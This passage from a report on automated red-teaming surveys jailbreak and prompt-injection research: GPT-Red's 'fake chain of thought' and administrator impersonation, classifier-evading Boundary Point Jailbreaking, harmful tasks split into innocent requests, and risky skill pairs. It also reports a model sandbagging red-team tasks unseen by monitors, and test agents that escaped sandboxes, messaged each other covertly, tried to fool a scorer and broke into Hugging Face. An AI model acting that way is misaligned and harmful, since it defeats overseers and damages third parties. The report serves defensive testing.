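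On the 15 goals in the training set, such as getting a model to produce insults or software product keys, attacks succeeded 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. On six other goals held out of training, including malware and code that loads non-existent packages, success rose only from 21% to 29%. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on these six, but a team choosing by the researchers' validation tests would have picked the 29% version, which did best on those tests.

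No attack succeeded on some of the unfamiliar goals, because the large model had changed the goal while rewriting it, so the attacker and the detector were working with different goals. On others, success peaked early in training, which suggests that the attacker was becoming too specialised in the goals it had been trained on. Its successful attacks were also slightly less diverse than those of the untrained model. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes improved both diversity and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

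The study extends automated search to new harms more than to new techniques. Another model generated the disguises, such as framing a request as a hypothetical scenario, so the attacks were mostly variants and recombinations of known techniques, aimed at different targets.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained mainly to find prompt injections. Its training started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as the company spends on reinforcement learning for its recent commercial models.

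Each round of self-play begins with a realistic task for the defending model, such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red is allowed to change a limited piece of untrusted material that the defender will read, such as one search result. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender follows the attack's instructions. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and more complex attacks followed as the defenders improved.

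In early self-play experiments with a single defender, the attacker still often settled on a narrow group of strategies. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders with different strengths. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

#### Comparison with people and with an untrained model

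OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition that differed from its training scenarios. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of this advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests, so the training also helped. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

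These results seem to conflict with the contest in which people beat automated search. GPT-Red is a newer and stronger attacker, but the studies also measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted the humans' successes as a group, while the *GPT-Red* paper describes its measure as an average success rate. A group can break nearly everything even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 94% of the time.

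OpenAI's researchers write that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used false data to make a message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Impersonation is an old technique, but the result shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real product.

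#### Was the "fake chain of thought" new?

The best evidence that GPT-Red can find new attacks is one that OpenAI calls "fake chain of thought". The attack text imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the model mistakes the text for its own reasoning. In its announcement, OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, relays the team's statement that they had never seen it before. The attack's success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red's attacks.

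The research paper makes a narrower claim. A footnote calls the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery and credits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell with finding it in concurrent work. Their discovery is good evidence that the weakness was real and not a quirk of OpenAI's tests. It also means other researchers found the attack without GPT-Red.

It is less clear that the attack belongs to a new class. In 2025, the trained attacker in Nasr and colleagues' study had already beaten several defences by imitating system-level instructions, and imitating the model's own reasoning extends that approach. OpenAI also reduced the problem with the same training it used against other prompt injections, whereas a new class should need a different kind of fix, so this is a borderline case. Even so, an automated attacker found a technique its developers did not know, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against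 it before release.

By then, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those in messages sent straight to the model). AISI still found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing. The results are compatible because GPT-Red had less training on such jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images. A reader who saw only the 0.05% figure could easily have overestimated how hard the model was to misuse.

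### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Automatic search is hard for an outsider who cannot see a classifier's ratings. If the classifier blocks every draft, they all get the same score, and the program has no basis for choosing which one to improve. Developers could therefore hope that withholding the ratings would stop automated attackers, even if a few skilled people still got through.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that this hope was mistaken. Their program, developed at AISI, starts with easier versions of the task and looks for test cases that some draft attacks pass and others fail. It makes small random changes to the drafts, keeps those that do better on these cases and moves on to harder versions. In a simpler test setting, random search without these steps never found a working attack.

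The finished attack is a string of odd-looking text placed in front of a harmful question. The researchers tested it on biology questions that the program had not seen, and scored the answers by the technical details they contained. Against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the average score of the answers that came through rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic follow-up prompting. Against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, the average score reached 75.6%. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded under the same conditions.

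The search used 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, which cost only about $330 and $210 respectively. Those prices exclude most of the work. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* notes that the method took months to develop and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The search also ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have been banned after so many blocked requests. The program defeats only the classifier, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that a person had found to get past the main model's trained refusals.

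The method is more plausibly a new class of attack than the fake chain of thought, because it needs a different kind of defence. Davies and colleagues argue that a safeguard that examines one interaction at a time will have difficulty stopping it, and they recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. They also acknowledge that the method draws on the Boundary Attack of 2018, which fooled image classifiers using only the classifiers' final decisions. As with the optimised suffixes of 2023, the method's level depends on whether the list of known attacks covers older research like this.

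In either case, people invented the method and the program carried it out. The result shows what skilled researchers can do with automation, but their targets were already in public use, so it is not an example of finding an attack before release.

### Agents that improve attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers also tried to automate part of the work of inventing attack methods. They gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published methods for finding adversarial strings, including the suffix search by Zou and colleagues. In each round, an agent used the earlier results to write a new version of a search program, then ran it with a fixed amount of computation. Like the suffix search, these programs need access to a model's internals, but a developer could run them on its own models.

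One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their programs against a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested the programs on 40 others about weapons. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of these. In two separate runs, the agents' best programs succeeded on 75% and 80%. The researchers picked each run's best program by its score on the same 40 requests, so these figures may be a little high, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The agents' programs worked better on new requests even though they fitted the original request less closely than the published methods did.

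In another experiment, the agents practised making small open models output random strings, a task with no harmful content. The researchers then used the resulting programs against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best programs got it to output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. Printing a word is only a stand-in for a real attack, but the agents had never worked on this model or this task.

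#### Recombination or invention?

To test how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers removed the library and left only the original suffix search. They compared results on the random-string task using an error score, where lower is better.

| Agent | Best error score with the full library | Best error score with one earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
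| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Even the scores in the last column do not show what an agent can invent without drawing on earlier work, because the agents still had internet access. Opus 4.6 used it to find another published method.

The history of the programs also points to recombination. The most successful line of programs on random strings merged one published method with part of another, and Opus 4.6 then tried 46 variations that changed only the settings. The researchers found new ideas mainly in ways to free a search that had stopped improving, such as randomly changing part of the string. These helped less than the recombinations did. On random strings, the best program with such a feature had an error score of 0.37, compared with 0.12 for the best recombination. The program that reached 80% on the weapons requests used one such feature, iterated local search, which was already an established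 technique in optimisation. A plain hybrid of published methods reached 75%, a difference of only two requests out of 40.

*Claudini* describes its algorithms as novel in the abstract, but reports in the discussion that the researchers "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". This fits the finding by Dabas and colleagues that later jailbreaks mostly reuse earlier skills. The *Claudini* researchers regard their results as a lower bound, because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person can examine half-formed ones. They may well be right, and developers have since released stronger models. For now, *Claudini* is good evidence that agents can recombine known methods better than people had, but not that they can invent new ones.

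### What the score and the environment leave out

An automated attacker learns only from failures that its scorer recognises, and it also learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. In one of OpenAI's self-play exercises, the defender was told not to use emojis or symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the reply as a violation. When Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements in one *Claudini* run, it began to exploit the test, for instance by making its strings longer than the rules allowed. Its score on the practice request improved, but the attacks did not work better on new requests. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more exploitation of the scorer when they used a single garak detector directly as the attacker's reward, and the attacks also became simpler.

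People can catch false successes by reading the attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with all of theirs. Missed successes are harder to catch, because people have little reason to read a reply that scored zero. For example, an automatic scorer given only transcripts would have missed GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices.

Requiring attacks to be realistic can exclude whole classes of attack. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, it rejected attacks that did not resemble plausible conversations. This rule avoids wasting effort on nonsense, but it would probably have excluded the gibberish suffixes of 2023 and the odd strings that Boundary Point Jailbreaking produces.

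The training environment also limits what GPT-Red can find. GPT-Red can alter only one tool result or a restricted set of files, chosen by its developers, so it can show that a surface they already suspected is weak but cannot discover one they left out. None of the automated attackers described here found a new attack surface. There is strong evidence that they find variants and recombinations of known attacks, but only a few borderline cases suggest that they find new classes. Of those cases, only the fake chain of thought came from the attacker's own search for a strategy. People therefore still have to decide where the automated attacker should look when a product gains a new feature.

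An attacker may also find nothing because it did not try hard enough. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A team that used such a model as its attacker could mistake a lack of effort for a strong safeguard. As a partial check, the team can include a target with a weakness it already knows how to exploit. If the attacker misses that weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist.

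## Testing combinations of requests, models and tools

GPT-Red attacks one agent at a time, and human testers usually work on one product, so both can miss compositional risk. Testers can look for it before release, but they have to choose which requests, models and tools to combine, then run them together.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose a company has one AI agent that can read customer records but cannot contact outsiders, and another that can email outsiders but cannot see the records. Neither agent can leak the records alone, but they can do it together if they can message each other.

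Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this with only three capabilities, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and *f*, where *f* is forbidden. The system has one rule: anyone who has both *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> can reach *f*. Agent A has only *u*<sub>1</sub>, and agent B has only *u*<sub>2</sub>. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that an agent can reach from that set by applying the rules:

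- cl({*u*<sub>1</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>1</sub>}
- cl({*u*<sub>2</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>2</sub>}
- cl({*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *f*}

Spera counts a set as safe if its closure, meaning everything that can be reached from it under the rules, contains nothing forbidden. By this definition, each agent is safe alone, but the two together are not. The result depends on a rule with two conditions that must both be met. If every rule had only one condition, at least one agent could already reach alone anything the two could reach together, and testing each agent separately would be enough.

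The theorem proves that a system can be unsafe even when every part of it is safe. One counterexample is enough to prove this, so the theorem does not show that combinations are usually unsafe, or that any particular product is. A developer who knew every rule in a system could still compute the closure and show that the system was safe. This is rarely possible with a language model, because the model may use a tool in a way that nobody wrote down.

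Spera acknowledges that the mathematics was already known in fields such as logic programming, and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. The paper examines 900 records of tasks that involve several tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more things at once. This shows only that rules with several conditions are common. It is not a rate of harm, since most such steps are ordinary, such as booking a flight, which may require both a price and a visa check.

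The most useful idea for testers is the minimal unsafe set, a combination that reaches a forbidden outcome but stops doing so if any part is removed. In Spera's framework, a system is unsafe exactly when it contains such a set, so a team with a full list could quickly check any new combination against it. Spera appears to be mistaken in stating that checking whether a given set is minimal is computationally hard. For a set of five parts, the check takes six quick calculations, one for the whole set and one with each part removed. Finding all the minimal sets is hard because there can be an enormous number of them.

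The framework also assumes that adding a capability never makes a system safer. But real products contain filters and approval steps meant to prevent harm, so removing one can also create a danger.

### A strong safe model and a weak unsafe one

Tests before release usually check whether a single model will help with something harmful. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied how an attacker could combine a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak one that usually complied but often lacked the skill to carry them out. Many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. An attacker can give the difficult part to the strong model and the harmful part to the weak one, without jailbreaking the strong model.

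| Task | Models | Best result with one model | Result with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images of everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 4% | 14% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 30% |
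| Explicit images of people doing yoga | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 12% | 54% |

The single-model results include attempts in which one model did both parts of the task, so splitting the task alone does not explain the gains. In another experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to lower simulated Twitter users' opinions of a politician. Combining models improved the success rate by 5% when the tweets had to persuade one user and by 33% when they had to persuade two at once.

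The first row of the table shows the largest gain for code. Mistral 7B, a different weak model, succeeded 24.3% of the time alone and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus. An AI model wrote the programming problems, and GPT-4 judged the code because expert review would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so for some tasks a good jailbreak might have worked better than adding a second model.

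These models are now old, but newer research has found similar effects. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used harmless outputs from a safeguarded model to close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) found that a weaker model without safeguards improved at cybersecurity tasks by asking a safer one questions that looked like ordinary technical work.

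A red team that tested only the strong model would see it refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, as its developer intends. To find the risk from combining models, the team has to measure how much the new model adds to what an attacker can already do with public models. A test before release can cover only the models that exist at the time. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that developers should keep red-teaming a model for as long as it is in use, since every new model from any company creates new combinations.

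### Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

An attacker can also split a task into separate requests to the same model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this with 253 harmful tasks, such as altering invoices and falsifying audit records. The tasks took place in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage, messaging and a code-sharing site. The researchers gave each task to an agent either whole or as three to nine smaller requests. They cleared the conversation between requests, as if each had come from a different account, but kept the agent's changes to files and databases.

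Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks, and splitting them roughly doubled its success rate, from 15.7% to 32.0%.

The researchers also gave the whole tasks to a small model altered not to refuse. It completed none of them, so an attacker would have needed a more skilled agent. Agents that failed at split tasks usually did so because they made mistakes. Refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of any agent's failures, so better agents might complete more of these tasks. That has not happened consistently so far. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attribute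 to overthinking.

These success rates do not apply to harmful tasks in general, because the researchers designed the tasks to be easy to split. They also had an AI model write the smaller requests so that none would look harmful alone. Three safety classifiers each labelled about 97% of the requests harmless. Some requests may still be closer to disguised jailbreaks than to the invoice fraud described earlier, where every request is ordinary office work. The result is serious for developers either way, because the agents did the harm and seldom refused. Kothamasu and colleagues also cite a real case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers divided a cyberattack into smaller tasks for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

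A safeguard that checks one request at a time is unlikely to catch a harmful task split across several requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that split requests were much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks, and that judging a user's requests together consistently worked better than judging each one alone. A red team should therefore test the system that monitors accounts as well as the model. It should also spread some attacks over several accounts, because a monitor that tracks only one account will miss requests sent from the others.

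### Pairs of skills that pass inspection alone

Many agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that let them do new things, such as reading a calendar or posting to a website. Public marketplaces offer thousands of skills and usually check each one separately, but an agent with two skills installed can use both in the same session.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. They used a program to label each skill with up to eight capabilities, and they defined ten forbidden patterns, such as being able to both read files and send data over the internet. On their own, 651 skills matched no pattern. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 47,075 (22.25%) matched at least one.

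The 22.25% figure counts structural candidates, which are pairs that an error-prone scanner flagged as able to do harm in principle. Wang and colleagues had two AI models and then a person review 200 of the scanner's matches. After weighting the sample, they estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). This is a share of matches rather than pairs, because one pair can match several patterns. The central estimate implies that at most about 7% of the 211,575 pairs carried a real risk.

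In one test of harmful actions, the researchers gave three Claude models the text of two skills and directly asked them to download and run a suspicious program. Each model had nine trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the program every time, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to download it but not run it in eight trials and refused in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. In an earlier set of 81 trials with simplified skill descriptions, the models attempted harmful calls in 17, none of which were trials where the harmful instruction arrived by prompt injection.

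Wang and colleagues then tested whether the skills made a difference by giving six other models the same harmful request and changing only which skills they had. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair of skills and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. In this test, the models' willingness to obey a harmful request mattered more than the combination of skills. A red team that tested only the risky pair could easily have blamed the combination for a failure that also occurred without it.

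Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, provide better evidence that the combination itself can matter. They began with eight harmful outcomes, such as stealing passwords, and worked out which two abilities each would require. They then searched 4,000 public skills for pairs that supplied those abilities and selected 70 for each outcome. About 98% of the skills passed security checks on their own. The researchers ran each pair in an isolated environment and counted a success only if the harm occurred.

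When the prompt hinted at how to connect the two skills, unmodified pairs of skills caused the harm in 27.9% of trials on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also compared ways of choosing pairs, using prompts that described only a harmless task. Pairs chosen by working back from the harmful outcome caused it 17.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for pairs whose descriptions were related to the outcome and 3.1% for random pairs.

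These results are compatible with the control that Wang and colleagues ran. When a user openly asks for something harmful, the outcome depends mostly on whether the model agrees, but when the request is harmless, whether harm follows can depend on which skills are available. Working backwards is also useful to testers, because it found harmful pairs more than five times as often as random choice. But the 17.0% figure overstates the danger to ordinary users, who do not deliberately choose skills that can steal passwords together.

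### Failures that need three parts

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found compositional failures that testing every pair of components would miss. The failures occurred in agents that revise their own harness, the software around a model that includes its memory, instructions, skills and tools. There was no attacker, and the updates came from existing methods for improving agents.

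In their example, a rule lets members of an authorised group use any listed bank account. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a company account to the agent's memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they let Bob use an account that nobody meant him to use.

To test a pair of updates, the researchers ran four versions of the agent: one with neither update, one with each update alone and one with both. They counted a compositional failure only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, could still do its task with each one alone, and did something unsafe with both. Three updates give eight versions, and all seven with fewer than three updates had to pass.

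| Test environment | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few triples to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 18 failures among triples are the most important finding because a team that had tested every part and every pair would have approved all of them. The failure rates are much less informative. All the AgentDojo tests used variations on a single request to calculate a refund, with only eleven updates, so the 15 failures there may reflect a few underlying problems. Three-way failures were rare on Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of work. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B. Since models can behave differently from one run to the next, a tester who finds a three-way failure should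 repeat the smaller combinations several times before concluding that the failure requires all three parts.

### The ChatGPT agent chain

The studies so far used research environments, but one well-documented case involves a commercial product. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the US testing centre CAISI on the security of ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them.

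CAISI's team then combined the two flaws with an agent hijack, an attack that takes control of what an AI agent does. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

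CAISI found the chain after release. Early access to the agent had helped its team learn how the system worked, but OpenAI writes that the team "later red-teamed the released system". NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but gives no details of the chain or its timing.

The case supports the sceptics on one point, because OpenAI released a product with a serious combined weakness that earlier testing had not removed. But CAISI found the weakness through deliberate testing, not by investigating an attack, which shows that a red team can find such weaknesses. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the search required a public release, so the same experts might have found the chain earlier if they had attacked a complete version before launch.

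People who label a software flaw "not exploitable" usually assume that the other protections will hold. In this case that assumption failed once the testers could hijack the agent. A team can keep a list of such flaws and try them again with each new method of hijacking. Finding these combinations also requires people with different skills to work together, as the CAISI team did, because a software security expert may not think of manipulating the model and a jailbreak expert may not recognise a useful software flaw.

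The UK's AI Security Institute also found combined weaknesses when it tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. By testing the whole product, it found configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. The testing began in May 2025, before either release, and continued through both, but OpenAI does not say when the institute found these weaknesses.

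### How many combinations there are

An agent with 50 tools has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of tools, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. Testing each of these 251,125 combinations for one minute would take about 174 days. Adding one more tool would create 20,875 new combinations of two to four tools. Order can matter too, because reading a secret file and then opening a web page is different from opening the page first. Four tools can run in 24 orders, so the 230,300 sets of four give more than 5.5 million sequences.

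Software testers have long faced the same problem, and one of their solutions is a covering design, a set of tests arranged so that every combination of a chosen size appears in at least one test. This requires fewer tests than checking each combination separately, because a single test can include many combinations. For example, a session with ten tools available contains 45 pairs of tools.

In a simple design, the team divides the 50 tools into ten groups of five and runs one session for each pair of groups. These 45 sessions cover every pair of tools, because two tools from different groups appear together in the session that combines their groups, and two from the same group appear together in every session that includes their group. The same method can cover larger combinations if each session includes more groups.

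| Combinations to cover | Number with 50 tools | Tools available in each session | Sessions needed with this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,225 | 10 | 45 |
| Sets of three | 19,600 | 15 | 120 |
| Sets of four | 230,300 | 20 | 210 |

Related designs cover settings that can be on or off, such as memory, web access or a requirement for human approval. Ten such settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include all four on-off combinations for every pair of settings. These designs are particularly useful for finding dangers that appear when a protection is missing.

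However, two tools can be present in a test without the agent using them together. If an agent uses six of its 20 tools, the test covers at most 15 of the 4,845 possible sets of four. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same applies to updates to an agent. Two updates may both be present throughout testing but first interact months later, when a task needs both.

The 210 sessions in the table could therefore include every set of four but exercise very few of them. Testers should use the agent's logs to record which tools it called and whether information from one tool reached another. An agent that checks a calendar and then sends an unrelated email has used both tools but has not combined them. To exercise a particular combination, testers usually have to write a task that needs it. Refusals also reduce coverage, since an agent that refuses at the first step never reaches the later tools.

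### A procedure for testing combinations

A red team can rarely test every combination, so it should spend most of its time on those that could cause serious harm and less on the rest. The procedure below uses the example of an office assistant with 50 tools.

1. **List the forbidden outcomes.** Each one should describe an event in the world that a tester can check, such as "customer records leave the company without approval". A rule such as "the assistant must refuse malicious requests" would miss the case, because no single request may look malicious. The list should include harms to people outside the company, and someone who did not design the product should add to it.

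2. **Work backwards to the combinations that could cause each outcome.** A leak requires a way to read records and a way to send them out. If six tools can read records and four others can send data outside, there are 24 pairs to test instead of 1,225. If an attacker also needs a way to get instructions to the assistant, and five other tools bring in outside text, there are 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 sets of three instead of 19,600. The team should also include public AI models that an attacker could use for the parts that the assistant refuses. Some sessions should use a covering design or open-ended exploration to look for harms that are not on the list.

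3. **Test the combinations from end to end.** Testers should use the complete product with its filters, approval steps and account monitoring, and fill it with fake records so that a successful attack does no damage. They should try each task whole and in parts, from one account and from several. They should judge success by what happened to the records, because an assistant may write a reassuring reply after it has already sent them. When a combination fails, the team should remove one part at a time to find the smallest version that still fails, and should include a run with no added tools. That run would reveal whether the model simply obeys harmful requests, as in the control by Wang and colleagues.

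4. **Retest when a part changes.** If the company replaces one of the four sending tools, the team needs to repeat the six pairs and 30 sets of three that include it, and leave the others for the next full round. Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that works on a similar principle and looks mainly at combinations connected to whatever has changed. It prevented 20 of the 22 pairwise failures in AgentDojo and 18 of the 19 in Agent Security Bench, although it checked only about a third of the agent's actions in the first and a quarter in the second. A new model or a weaker approval rule affects every combination, so it calls for a full round. So may the release of a powerful open model by another company, even if the assistant itself has not changed.

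## The Hugging Face incident as a test of foresight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Experts already knew that such models could hack, and OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain them. The incident is therefore a rare check on whether testing models and their environment separately can predict what happens when the models run in that environment.

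The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to persist and to work with other agents.

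### From a note to a break-in

The sandboxes shared a service that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software packages. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message on the service to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had not planned for them to communicate this way. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. A month later, they gained administrator control of the service.

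On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Within 47 hours of the rebuilt service coming online, agents had reached the internet again, and they soon had a new message board. They then exploited another flaw in the service, which OpenAI had not known about.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing the affected credentials and reporting the attack to law enforcement. On 20 July, OpenAI found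 evidence that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI then brought in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board.

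Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag, or answer, for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

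The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models involved. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a strong interest in the result chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The count of agents is probably about right, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts and could account for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Their explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain, because it depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

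### What OpenAI saw before the attack

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
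| 5 July | An outage, then evidence that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and restarted evaluations two days later |

Agents had already used Hugging Face without permission on 26 May, when some of them found exposed credentials for the site and used them to create a repository. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and its report does not suggest that anyone noticed it at the time. Still, by the end of May the records of OpenAI's training runs contained unauthorised messages, unauthorised internet access and the use of other people's credentials.

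OpenAI's account suggests several reasons why nobody stopped the runs. Different teams saw different signs, and the company had no clear rule about which signs required halting an evaluation. Responders in July treated the problem mainly as a compromised server, which they repaired. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

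The July repair failed in the same way as a narrow fix for a jailbreak. OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used, but the sandboxes still shared a service that could reach the internet, so the agents needed only a variant of what they had done before.

### Was it predictable?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, argues that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products while attempting a benchmark. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging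 Face incident*, by an analyst who had studied ExploitGym, also concludes that the attack required no jump in hacking skill beyond what earlier tests had shown.

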